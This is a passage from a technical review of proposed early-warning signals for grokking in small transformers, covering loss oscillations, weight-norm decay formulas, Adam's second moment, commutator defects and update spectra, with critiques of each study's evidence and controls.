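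A different use of the loss curve is to decide early on whether a run is worth continuing. Notsawo and colleagues noticed that the loss of networks that later grok tends to oscillate, and asked whether the oscillations were already visible near the start. Their method takes the training loss over the first 400 steps, filters out the slow trend and applies a Fourier transform, which splits the remaining curve into waves of different frequencies. Adding up the energy of all the waves gives a single score, called the activity:

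```
activity = ∫ |F(L)(ω)|² dω = ∫ L(t)² dt
```

Here L is the filtered loss and F(L)(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. The two integrals are equal up to a constant by Parseval's theorem. The score is therefore the variance of the loss around its trend, multiplied by the length of the window, and a few lines of code could compute it without a Fourier transform.

Notsawo and colleagues connect the oscillations to the loss surface. If training followed the gradient g in infinitely small steps, the loss would change at a rate of −‖g‖², and that rate would itself change at a rate of 2gᵀHg, where H is the Hessian. The second expression involves the curvature along the gradient, which also governs loss spikes. But it doesn't fully explain the oscillations, because the loss could never rise with infinitely small steps and oscillates only when the steps are long enough to overshoot.

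They trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on half of all addition problems modulo 97, over a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths. They then compared heat maps of the activity in the first 400 steps and the validation accuracy at step 10,000. The patterns look similar. If the match is reliable, a researcher could screen settings with 4% of the training steps of full runs.

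However, a similarity between heat maps is weak evidence. It has no alarm threshold, so it gives no rate of misses or false alarms. The grid also varies the settings that affect both quantities. Generalization was best at small learning rates and small weight decay, so a rule based only on the settings might have done just as well without measuring the loss. A better test would hold the settings fixed and check whether the score separates random seeds that grok from seeds that don't. High learning rates are another problem because they increased the oscillations without leading to grokking.

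Notsawo and colleagues also defined success broadly, counting every run that generalized as grokking, whether or not there was a long delay. Memorization can take fewer than 300 steps, so the 400-step window can extend past it.

To decide when a run had failed, they fitted a curve to the step at which networks generalized. The curve had the form a·r^(−γ) + b, where r is the fraction of the data used for training and a, γ and b are fitted constants. They stopped any run that had not generalized 1,000 steps after the predicted time. The curve also forecasts timing, but it depends on the size of the training set and not on anything measured during the run.

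### A formula for the delay

With weight decay, the weight norm follows a simpler course than the slingshot cycle, falling once the network has memorized its training data. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) treat grokking as the moment when the norm reaches a critical value, and estimate how long that takes.

The derivation starts from the weight decay step, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. If the gradients were negligible, each step would multiply V, the squared norm of all the weights, by (1 − ηλ)², so log V would fall by about 2ηλ per step. V would then take about log(V_mem/V*)/(2ηλ) steps to fall from V_mem, its value at memorization, to a critical value V*.

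AdamW's gradient steps are not negligible, because the division by √v enlarges even tiny gradients and keeps rebuilding some of the weights. Truong and colleagues therefore add a correction factor κ, the measured rate of decline divided by 2ηλ:

```
delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2·κ·η·λ)
```

The delay runs from the first step with 99% training accuracy to the first step with 99% validation accuracy. In one-layer transformers κ was about 0.24, so V fell roughly four times more slowly than it would have under weight decay alone. A straight line fitted log V well during this phase, with a median R² of 0.97 across 39 runs.

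If η = 0.001, λ = 1, κ = 0.24 and V has to shrink to a quarter of its value, the predicted delay is ln 4/(2κηλ) ≈ 1.386/0.00048, or about 2,900 steps. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay would double the delay. Raising the ratio from 4 to 8 would lengthen it by only half, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio.

Truong and colleagues calibrated the formula on runs of a one-layer transformer with about 220,000 parameters, trained on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. This gave κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501. They kept both numbers fixed and predicted the delay in other runs from V_mem alone. The average error was 17.7% on 26 runs with different learning rates and weight decay, whose delays spanned a 41-fold range. Runs that differ only in their random seed vary by about 20%, so there was little room for improvement. Adding runs of a network without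 attention layers raised the average error to 18.0% over 34 runs, and adding other moduli raised it to 23.3% over 46 runs. The formula did worst on the smallest modulus, 53, where the average error was 67%.

This predicts grokking better than any signal found in the loss curve so far. For a network that memorizes at step 200 and groks around step 3,000, the prediction would come nearly 2,800 steps before grokking, with a typical error of about 500 steps. The percentage errors only cover runs that grokked, though, so they leave out false alarms.

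It is less clear that measuring the weight norm improves the prediction. The predicted delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), and both η and λ are known before training starts. In the paper's regressions, η and λ each accounted for nearly all of the variation (R² of 0.98 and 0.99), while the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after grokking accounted for almost none (0.08). Truong and colleagues also find that V*/V_mem is more stable within an architecture than V*. If that ratio were exactly constant, the formula would reduce to a constant divided by ηλ, and there would be no need to measure the norm. Comparing the formula with this simpler rule on the same held-out runs would show how much the measurement adds.

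The constant κ has not been derived from Adam's settings either, and it varies between architectures, from 0.37 in one two-layer transformer to 0.175 in another. Using the one-layer value of 0.24 would make the predicted delay about 54% too long for the first and 27% too short for the second, so the formula can't be used on a new architecture until a run on that architecture has grokked.

It also needs moderate weight decay. At λ = 0.01, the networks did not grok within 50,000 steps, which is consistent with the delay of roughly 300,000 steps that the formula gives with the calibrated values. At λ = 2, weight decay can shrink the weights before the network has finished memorizing, and some runs never fully generalized. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also finds that too little or too much weight decay causes failure, with normal development in between.

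To find out whether the falling norm causes grokking, Truong and colleagues intervened at the moment of memorization. All three untouched runs grokked. None of the three grokked when they held the norm fixed, and none of another three did when they switched off weight decay, even after 30,000 steps. (Networks can grok without weight decay, as earlier experiments showed, but it may take hundreds of thousands of steps.)

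In a further intervention, multiplying all the weights by 0.9 cut V by 19%, which according to the formula should bring grokking forward by about 420 steps. Instead, the median delay grew by 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 fewer to 419 more. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a smaller norm is not enough to bring grokking forward.

Truong and colleagues argue that the weight vector must also change direction. In the runs that grokked, it had rotated about 47° from its direction at memorization, compared with only 10° to 13° in the runs with a frozen norm or no weight decay. Scaling every weight by the same factor changes the vector's length but not its direction, which would explain why the shortcut failed. In normal training, weight decay drives both changes, so the norm can change alongside grokking without causing it.

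### Weight norms compared with changes in the outputs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, compared weight norms directly with a signal taken from the network's outputs. Their method measures the network on a probe set, a fixed set of 100 training examples. At each step it records the log-probability that the network gives to each correct answer, and summarizes the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Over a window of training, it fits a linear rule that predicts the next quantiles from recent ones, and uses the rule to reconstruct the whole window. The residual is the relative error of that reconstruction. A high residual means that the network's confidence is changing in a way that a simple linear rule can't reproduce, which can happen while its accuracy stays the same.

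An alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose this rule by judgement and did not tune it. They tested it on two-layer transformers trained on modular addition for up to 6,000 steps, excluding runs that generalized early because of strong weight decay.

On new random seeds, the alarm came before grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also went off in six of the twelve runs that did not grok. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the lead is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, with five grokking runs and eleven others, the same rule raised no alarms. Halving the threshold and dropping the requirement of two windows detected all five grokking runs on the new seeds, but raised false alarms in eleven of the other twelve. Some of these false alarms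 may have been early, since a network that would have grokked at step 7,000, after training ended, was counted as not grokking.

The comparison with weight norms depends on the question. Wang and colleagues first scored each of 22 runs by the highest value that a signal reached, and asked how often a grokking run outscored one that did not grok. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. The weight norm scored 0.98 and its step-to-step change 0.99, while the residual scored 0.41, worse than guessing. (Under the alarm-based scoring on the new seeds, the residual had reached 0.93.)

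However, the norm's near-perfect score uses the highest value over a whole run, which is only known at the end, so it is not a forecast. The runs also differed in weight decay, which affects both the norm and the chance of grokking within 6,000 steps. The norm may have scored well largely because it reflected the weight decay setting, which the experimenters had chosen.

To test timing, Wang and colleagues set each signal's threshold on one group of seeds, aiming for false alarms in half the runs that did not grok, and applied it to another group. The residual flagged three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps. The norm raised no alarms. This may be due more to a badly placed threshold than to an uninformative signal, and they accept that a fair comparison would need thresholds suited to each signal's range. Since weight decay makes the norm fall before grokking, it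 would make sense to trigger the alarm at a low value or after a given proportional drop.

The residual seems to pick out periods when the network is easily disturbed. Random changes of about 1% to the weights shifted accuracy roughly three times as much in windows with a high residual as in windows with a low one. When Wang and colleagues sorted the same experiments by weight norm instead, the high-norm windows were more robust. But halving the learning rate whenever the alarm went off did not reliably speed up grokking, and one run in ten failed to grok, whereas no run failed when the learning rate was halved at a fixed or random step.

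## Adam's second moment during grokking

In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) argue that a network that has memorized its training data cannot generalize until Adam's second moment v has grown large enough. If they are right, v would determine when grokking happens, rather than the loss or the weight norm, and a monitor could compare v with a known limit.

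### The argument for spectral gating

Acharya and Dhakal expect memorizing solutions to fill a broad, flat region of the loss surface, because a network can store a table of sums in many ways. They expect the generalizing solution to lie in a narrow, sharply curved valley. That solution represents numbers as waves and adds them through interference, which small errors in frequency or phase would spoil.

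They start from the 2/η limit on sharpness for plain gradient descent. To adapt it to Adam, they replace η with η/(√v + ε), which gives this condition:

```
sharpness < (2/η)·(√v + ε)
```

The proposed mechanism is called spectral gating. After memorization, gradients are small and so is Adam's second moment, v, which keeps the limit on sharpness below the sharpness of the generalizing solution. Later the gradients fluctuate, partly because of slingshots, and v builds up. Once the limit has risen far enough, the network can settle into the generalizing solution. On this account, the delay in grokking is the time v takes to grow.

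Acharya and Dhakal trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on addition modulo P. They used full-batch AdamW with η = 0.0001, weight decay 0.1 and β₂ = 0.999, on a grid that varied P from 11 to 97 and ε from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1. Each setting ran for a million steps. Below P = 23 the networks did not generalize, which they attribute to a lack of capacity in the embeddings. From P = 67 upwards the networks generalized without a delay, supposedly because memorizing so many sums had become too demanding. Spectral gating is meant to explain only the range in between. The delay there was longest at P = 41, where it lasted about 200,000 steps and the sharpness reached 721 times the initial limit.

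### What the 721-fold excess measures

The "initial limit" is 2ε/η, the value of the formula when v is zero, so the ratio depends heavily on ε. At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the limit would be 0.0002, and a ratio of 721 would mean a sharpness of only 0.14. At ε = 10⁻⁴, near the value that worked best in the grid, it would mean a sharpness of about 1,440.

In a real run, v is never zero because it accumulates squared gradients from the first step. The condition at P = 41 requires √v to be about 720 times ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, steady gradients of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per parameter would be enough.

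The formula also leaves out momentum. According to the expression in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), momentum raises the limit 19-fold at β₁ = 0.9, which reduces the excess from 721-fold to about 38-fold.

Another problem is that each parameter has its own v, which a single value of √v can't represent. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1, and √v of 1 and 0.001. The sharpness is 100, from the first parameter. Adam's rescaling divides each curvature by √v, giving 100 and 1,000, so the second parameter would become unstable first. The paper doesn't compare the preconditioned sharpness with 38/η, which would be the appropriate comparison.

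### Why v cannot build up for 200,000 steps

Acharya and Dhakal describe v as accumulated gradient variance and derive their theory for noisy gradients. But they trained on full batches, so their gradients had no sampling noise. In their experiments, v was a running average of squared exact gradients, which can still be large if the weights oscillate.

More importantly, v doesn't take 200,000 steps to catch up with the squared gradients. At β₂ = 0.999, if they jump to a new level and stay there, v completes 99% of the change in about 4,600 steps. If v rises late in a run, the gradients must have grown shortly before, and the theory would need an explanation for why they grew then.

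A weaker version of the idea has good support, since a growing v lets Adam enter sharper regions. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with "frozen Adam", which fixes v at its value from the middle of an earlier run, and sharpness mostly stopped rising once training reached the stability limit. Under ordinary Adam, each period of instability produced large gradients, which raised v and made the sharper region stable. But in these image classifiers the cycle repeated within 200 steps, and curvature rose before v did.

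Lowering the learning rate η raises the limit, just as raising v does, so it should shorten the delay if the gate caused it. In the transformers that Truong and colleagues trained, a lower η lengthened the delay. But lowering η also slows weight decay and every other movement of the weights, which could hide the effect of a gate. A fairer test would lower η at the moment of memorization and strengthen the weight decay to keep the product of the two constant.

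### Whether generalizing solutions are sharper

Direct measurements give mixed support for the claim about sharpness. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and measured their sharpness at the end of training. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training towards flat regions by computing the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The table gives averages over three seeds. For SAM, it gives the range of these averages across settings.

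| Transformer | No weight decay (memorized) | Weight decay | Weight decay and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, modulo 113 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.1 to 66 |
| 1 layer, modulo 97 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 6.5 |
| 2 layers, modulo 113 | 7.0 | 59,000 | 1.5 to 275 |
| 2 layers, modulo 97 | 4.1 | 23,000 | 2.0 to 189 |

Nearly all the runs with weight decay grokked, and none of the runs without it did. In the one-layer transformers, the networks that grokked were clearly sharper than those that only memorized. The two-layer results are less clear. Without SAM, the average validation accuracy had fallen to 88% and 82% by the end, so the enormous values may come from networks that had become unstable after grokking. With SAM, some networks that grokked were flatter than those that only memorized, though the spread between seeds was large.

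The memorizing networks may look flat partly because they are confident in their answers, which also complicates the comparison. Under the cross-entropy loss that Harwani used, curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident, and without weight decay that confidence keeps growing.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found the opposite using a different measure, relative flatness, which combines the curvature with respect to the last layer's weights with the size of those weights. Lower values mean a flatter solution. In a two-layer transformer, relative flatness stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply as generalization began, so by this measure the generalizing solution was flatter. Harwani objects that the measure can change with the network's confidence even when all of its answers stay the same.

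SAM also produced a result that fits poorly with spectral gating. On its own, SAM found very flat solutions, but none of the 180 runs grokked. Combined with weight decay, it made grokking happen up to four times sooner, measured in epochs, although each SAM step needs two gradient computations. If sharpness kept networks out of the generalizing solution, pressure towards flatness should have delayed grokking. Harwani suggests that SAM makes the memorizing solution unstable once weight decay has shrunk the weights. This instability would push the network out of memorization, whereas in spectral gating, instability keeps the network from reaching the generalizing solution.

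### Grokking without Adam

Acharya and Dhakal also claim that generalization on these tasks requires an adaptive optimizer. As evidence, they trained networks with plain stochastic gradient descent plus noise of equal strength in every direction. Over a million steps and a wide range of noise levels, these networks never generalized fully, though at one noise level test accuracy reached 60–80%, better than without noise. Acharya and Dhakal conclude that Adam succeeds because it damps the noise in some directions and amplifies it in others.

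The comparison replaces Adam's scaling and adds noise at the same time, and the paper describes tuning the noise but not the learning rate. The stated protocol uses P = 23 and P = 67, both outside the range where the gate is supposed to cause the delay.

An earlier experiment contradicts the general claim by showing that grokking can occur without v. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), a two-layer network grokked modular addition when trained with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum, weight decay or added noise. Training with AdamW led to the same kind of wave-based solution in fewer steps and seemed to need less data, and momentum appeared to account for much of the advantage. Plain gradient descent has no v, and its limit stays at 2/η throughout training, yet generalization was still delayed. Gromov's network was simpler and used a squared-error loss, so v could still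 matter in other networks.

Plain gradient descent can fail to grok simply because it never fits the training data. In one test by Truong and colleagues, AdamW grokked in all three runs, while gradient descent at the same learning rate reached only about 2% accuracy on the training data. Because that network never memorized the data, the test does not show whether gradient descent can move from memorization to generalization. Adam may also favour certain solutions for reasons unrelated to stability. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) imitates Adam by using gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight.

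### The role of ε

The condition for spectral gating adds ε to √v, so a large ε should open the gate from the start. Part of the grid fits this prediction. For intermediate P, raising ε from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁴ made grokking faster, and only much larger values slowed it again.

Thilak and colleagues found the reverse on modular division, where smaller values of ε made grokking happen earlier and the run with the largest value never generalized. They had also shown on a quadratic loss that a larger ε raises the limit on curvature, so the limit should have been highest in the run that never generalized. Acharya and Dhakal reply that with a large ε, v never dominates the denominator and the limit never rises, but by their own formula the limit is already high when ε is large.

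A simpler explanation is that a large ε shortens the steps. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) also reports cases in which a large ε ended learning that would have continued with a smaller one. When ε is too small, steps can become too long. Acharya and Dhakal saw the weight norm grow without bound at ε = 10⁻¹⁵. If step length is the explanation, the best ε would depend on the size of the gradients, which differs between tasks and networks.

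Varying ε can't distinguish between the two explanations. Where ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update, the effective learning rate is η/ε and the stability limit (ignoring momentum) is 2ε/η, so changing ε alters both.

### Adam's state after generalization

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* also measured v directly, but its earliest measurement came more than 7,000 steps after grokking, whereas Acharya and Dhakal followed v through the delay and the transition. Its two-layer network, modelled on Gromov's, reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600. The checkpoints did not include the optimizer state, so the experimenters rebuilt it by training for another 1,000 steps from steps 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000.

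At step 20,000, √v was below ε for 87% of the parameters, and by step 50,000 this had risen to 99.8%. The rebuilt v omits gradients from before the restart. At β₂ = 0.999, they would still have had about 37% of the weight in the original average, so the real v at step 20,000 could have been larger, especially if gradients had been falling fast. The omission should hardly matter by step 50,000.

These measurements bear on spectral gating because the limit depends on v after grokking as well as before. When v fell below ε, the limit dropped almost to its minimum, yet test accuracy stayed at 100%. If the network had needed a larger v to stay at the generalizing solution, this drop would have forced it away from that solution.

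Optimizer swaps in the same paper indicate how flat this solution was. When training switched to plain gradient descent at step 20,000, a learning rate of 10⁵ was stable, but 10⁶ diverged. By the 2/η rule, the sharpness was very roughly between 0.000002 and 0.00002. AdamW's stability limit with v at zero, including momentum, is 38ε/η = 0.00038, well above that range. If the solution was about as flat when it formed, ε alone kept the gate open throughout, so something else must have caused the delay of about 3,500 steps between memorization and generalization. However, this network's squared-error loss and small output scale make all its curvatures tiny, so the result doesn't rule out a gate in Acharya and Dhakal's network.

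### Showing that v predicts grokking

In the runs that grokked, Acharya and Dhakal plot the v-based limit rising to the level of the sharpness around the time of generalization. They do not report lead times across random seeds, an alarm rule or a false alarm rate. Their results also provide evidence against a fixed threshold for v, since stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner but lowered the peak gradient variance.

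Adam's second moment, v, should rise somewhat whether or not there is a gate, because it averages squared gradients. In Gromov's network, gradient norms grew until the test loss peaked, just before grokking began. In the *Subspace Crystallization* network, the gradient norm peaked just after test accuracy reached 95%. Since v lags behind the gradients, the gradient norm would probably give an earlier warning. Monitoring v would be worthwhile only if it provided information that the gradient norm doesn't, perhaps in how v is distributed across parameters.

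A convincing test would save summaries of v for each layer, along with the preconditioned sharpness, from before memorization until well after grokking. It would compare random seeds at fixed settings, use an alarm rule chosen in advance, and include networks that never grok to check for false alarms. *Subspace Crystallization* measured how closely each hidden unit's weights follow a single wave. This measure rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also set off the alarm in all seven that never grokked.

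Showing that v causes grokking would require an intervention. Experimenters could copy a network at memorization, then continue training one copy with v frozen and another with v taken from a run that was about to grok. If v controls the onset of grokking, the first copy should fail to generalize and the second should generalize early. A third copy, with a lower learning rate chosen to give the same average step length, would show whether the pattern of v across parameters matters or only the size of the steps.

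## The geometry of gradient steps and recent updates before grokking

Adam's second moment averages squared gradients, so it cannot show whether successive steps push the network in the same direction. In a series of papers in 2026, Yongzhong Xu studied two signals that depend on direction. The commutator defect measures how much the outcome of two gradient steps depends on their order, and the spectrum of recent updates measures how many directions the weights have been moving in. Both changed before small transformers grokked, but the changes gave little indication of when grokking would happen. In language models, the update spectrum has mostly followed the validation loss.

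### Two gradient steps in either order

To compute the commutator defect, Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, draws two random minibatches, A and B. Starting from the current weights, Xu takes a plain gradient step on A and then one on B, returns to the start, and takes the same two steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of both steps:

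```
D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖ · ‖η·g_B‖)
```

These are only test steps, and the training run itself continues from the original weights.

If gradients were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. In reality, a step on A changes the gradient on B by about −η·H_B·g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. Working this through for both orders gives

```
D ≈ ‖H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖)
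```

The step size η cancels, but the gradients do not. Each term in the numerator contains one gradient, while the denominator contains two.

Suppose the losses on A and B are quadratic, with Hessians diag(2, 1) and [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and a shared minimum at the origin. At the point (1, 1), the gradients are (2, 1) and (2, 2). H_B·g_A is (3, 3) and H_A·g_B is (4, 2), so their difference is (−1, 1), and the numerator of D is its length, 1.41. The denominator is the product of the gradient lengths, 6.32, so D is about 0.22. At the point (0.01, 0.01), the curvature is the same, but both gradients are 100 times smaller. The numerator shrinks 100-fold and the denominator 10,000-fold, so D rises to 22.

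The defect can therefore rise a hundredfold just because gradients shrink, as they do once a network has memorized its training data. The numerator grows when the surface curves along different directions for different batches, so the defect isn't a pure measure of curvature either. With Hessians of diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 5), it would be zero at every point, even if both surfaces were a thousand times steeper.

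Shrinking gradients raise the defect less if curvature falls with them. Under cross-entropy loss, growing confidence lowers both, and if they fell in proportion the defect would stay roughly level. Xu reports that the arithmetic tasks that grok with weight decay showed comparable growth in the defect without it, but did not generalize. Gradients keep shrinking in runs without weight decay, so they could explain this growth, whereas a defect that stayed low would have ruled them out as the cause. Growing disagreement between batches would also produce this result. Plotting the defect's numerator and the gradient lengths separately would distinguish these explanations.

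### The alarm on three tasks

Xu's alarm goes off when the defect first exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. The move from (1, 1) to (0.01, 0.01) in the quadratic example would set it off. Each measurement is the median over nine pairs of batches for modular arithmetic and five for the other tasks. A pair takes four forward and backward passes, so measuring five pairs every 100 steps would add about 20% to the passes that training needs, and measuring them every 500 steps would add about 4%.

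After the first tests on modular arithmetic, Xu applied the same rule to two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it reads a string of brackets and predicts at each position how many are still open. All the networks in the table are transformers trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 1.

| | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
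|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Training examples | 4,704 | 2,048 | 50 |
| Test accuracy that counts as grokking | 90%, once | 98%, three times running | 98%, three times running |
| Runs that grokked | 12 of 12 | 12 of 13 | 15 of 16 |
| Runs with an alarm before grokking | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Lead in steps | 600 to 1,600 | 800 to 112,000 | 200 to 65,000 |

The arithmetic column covers four operations at a learning rate of 0.001, with three seeds each, while the other two columns pool several learning rates. (The law that Xu fitted to the Dyck runs uses only 14 of the 15.)

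Xu reports a sign test with p = 1/4,096 for the twelve arithmetic runs. This is the probability that the alarm would come first in every run if the alarm and grokking were equally likely to come first. But almost any event early in training, including memorization, would pass this test.

The alarm also went off in networks that never grokked. Xu trained the same transformer on two harder operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, and it grokked neither. The defect still grew to between 30 and 47 times its baseline, compared with at least 513 times in the networks that grokked. An alarm set at 100 times the baseline would have separated the two groups, but it would have gone off later. Early in training, when a warning would be most useful, the two sets of curves overlapped. Xu concludes that the defect indicates that the loss surface is reorganizing, but not whether the network will generalize.

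For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. The alarm may still have gone off in some of them.

A wider sweep on modular arithmetic suggests that the alarm also misses some events. The sweep covered four operations with three seeds at each of six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, for a total of 72 runs. Xu describes all four operations as grokking at every rate, but only 43 runs had a detectable onset. Many of the misses were probably at high learning rates, where the defect peaked at only 20 to 60 and grokking sometimes took a few hundred steps.

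### How well the alarm predicts timing

The alarm can precede grokking by tens of thousands of steps, mainly because it goes off early in every run, however late grokking comes. On SCAN, the alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Each row of the next table compares three runs that differ only in their random seed, listed from the earliest alarm to the latest.

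| Task | Learning rate | Step of alarm | Step of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 700; 1,000; 1,700 | 6,500; 7,200; 7,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 4,000; 16,000 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 1,000; 9,000; 13,500 | 44,000; 32,000; 29,000 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |

The alarm came at step 1,500 in two SCAN runs, but one of them took four times as long to grok as the other. In the slower set of Dyck runs, the network that grokked last had the earliest alarm. In the faster set, the alarm always came at step 200. Xu measured the defect every 100 steps in those runs, so step 200 falls within the three measurements that define the baseline, and the alarm could hardly have come sooner.

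On SCAN, an alarm that always went off at step 1,500 would have done about as well as the defect. It would have preceded grokking in all 12 networks that grokked, including the one that the defect missed.

Xu summarizes the leads with a power law. For SCAN, where t is the step at which the network groks, the fit is

```
lead = 0.149 · t^1.18
```

The fit is close, with an R² of 0.99. The exponent is above 1, as it is for Dyck (1.13) and modular arithmetic (1.27). Xu emphasizes this because it means that slower runs get proportionally more warning. But an alarm that always went off at the same step would produce the same pattern. With an alarm at step 1,500, networks that grokked at steps 4,000 and 100,000 would have lead times of 2,500 and 98,500 steps, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.14.

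The law also breaks down within the range of the data. For SCAN networks that take more than about 39,000 steps to grok, it predicts a lead longer than the whole run. For the one that grokked at step 115,000, it predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm roughly 25,000 steps before training began. The actual lead was 112,000 steps. The Dyck law fails in the same way beyond about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run took 68,000.

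The law is also hard to use for forecasting, since it gives the lead only once t is known. Solving it for t gives two answers for most alarm times. On SCAN, an alarm at step 1,400 would fit grokking around step 4,200 or 30,000. The learning rate, which is known in advance, is a better guide. On modular arithmetic, the time to grokking was roughly proportional to 1/η, much as in the weight-norm formula of Truong and colleagues.

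The leads also depend on the definition of grokking. In a separate analysis of three Dyck runs, Xu used the first time test accuracy reached 95%, instead of three successive measurements of at least 98%. The leads fell from 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps to 400, 1,200 and 800. On SCAN, the average fell from about 5,800 steps to 2,000. Much of the original lead was therefore the time the network took to go from good to nearly perfect accuracy. The arithmetic experiments used a single crossing of 90%, so the three exponents are based on slightly different definitions of grokking.

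The results on modular arithmetic are more encouraging. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came on average 1,117 steps before grokking, in runs that took about 2,700 steps. In a much slower run, with a third layer and weaker weight decay, the alarm came around step 185,000 and grokking around step 585,000, so the alarm is not always tied to the first few thousand steps. But an observer at step 185,000 could not have known that another 400,000 steps remained.

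### Interventions on the defect

To test whether the defect helps cause grokking, Xu changed the gradients during training. In the arithmetic networks, most of the weights' movement lay along a few directions, and Xu used 16 of these to represent the network's usual path. From step 500, after memorization, Xu reduced or removed the part of every gradient that pointed away from those 16 directions. Removing 75% of it delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

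As a control, Xu repeated the experiment with 16 random directions. Partial suppression shifted grokking by fewer than 50 steps, which Xu takes as evidence that the learned directions matter. But the control is weaker than it appears, because 16 random directions out of 290,000 contain only about 0.7% of a typical gradient's length. Weakening everything outside them mostly shrinks the whole gradient, and Adam cancels a uniform change in gradient size. Complete suppression prevented grokking with random directions as well. This shows that a network cannot grok while moving in only 16 dimensions, but not that grokking requires a large defect.

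Xu also tried to increase the defect. Every 50 steps, Xu pushed the arithmetic networks up to 500 times as far as a normal gradient step, along the direction in which the two step orders disagreed. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time.

The other tasks responded differently. On Dyck, a single push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and adding noise at right angles to the gradient brought it forward by about 40%. On SCAN, a single push stopped the network from grokking within the training budget. Noise moved grokking to about step 8,500, while three untouched runs took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps. That is about 11% faster than the fastest untouched run, although Xu reports a 32% speedup over that run. Untouched SCAN runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment had grokked by step 7,200, so ordinary variation between runs is larger than the effect.

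Suppressing the part of the gradient that points away from the usual path delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, the most consistent result of the interventions. But both kinds of intervention change both the defect and where the weights can go, so they don't show whether the defect itself causes grokking.

### The spectrum of recent updates

Xu's second signal needs no extra gradients, only saved copies of the weights. Subtracting each copy from the next gives a series of updates δ, each covering 100 or 200 training steps. Xu takes a window of about ten successive updates and computes the inner product of every pair:

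```
G_ij = ⟨δ_i, δ_j⟩
σ_k  = √(k-th largest eigenvalue of G)
g₂₃  = σ₂² − σ₃²
```

With ten updates, G is a 10 × 10 matrix no matter how large the network is. The singular values of the updates, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, each give the strength of movement along one direction. For example, if two updates of length 1 are identical, every entry of G is 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so all the movement lies along one direction. If they are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and neither direction dominates. The gap g₂₃ indicates whether a second direction stands out clearly from the rest.

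In modular arithmetic, g₂₃ peaked during memorization and had fallen by a factor of 15 to 110 by the time the network grokked. Across tasks, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports this pattern in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. The 24 consist of 12 networks that learned one arithmetic operation, 6 that learned two or three at once, 3 trained on Dyck and 3 on SCAN. The one exception without weight decay, a network learning a² + b², supports the signal because it eventually grokked, at step 41,700. The gap therefore seems to track grokking and not just the weight decay setting.

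But the count has serious problems as a test of prediction. Xu measures the decline by dividing the highest value before grokking by the value at grokking. This ratio can hardly fall below 1, and nobody can compute it until the network has grokked. The gap also declined in the Dyck and SCAN runs without weight decay, but Xu excludes these declines because they were gradual. A live monitor would need a rule for telling a gradual decline from a sharp one while it was in progress.

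The gap also depends on the length of the updates. If every update became 6.3 times shorter without changing direction, g₂₃ would fall 40-fold, which is the average decline that Xu found in the 12 single-operation networks. Saving the weights more often also changes the gap's scale. The gap peaked at 10 and 11 in two Dyck runs saved every 200 steps, and at 3.9 in a third saved every 50 steps. It oscillated as it fell in that third run and in a SCAN run that Xu saved more often, so the smooth declines in other runs may partly reflect infrequent saving.

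The ratio of neighbouring singular values does not depend on their overall scale. In modular arithmetic, the largest such ratio (weighted towards the stronger directions) averaged 1.4 before grokking with weight decay and 2.8 without it, and the two ranges did not overlap. This comparison shows whether a run uses weight decay, which the experimenter already knows, but it does not show when the network will grok.

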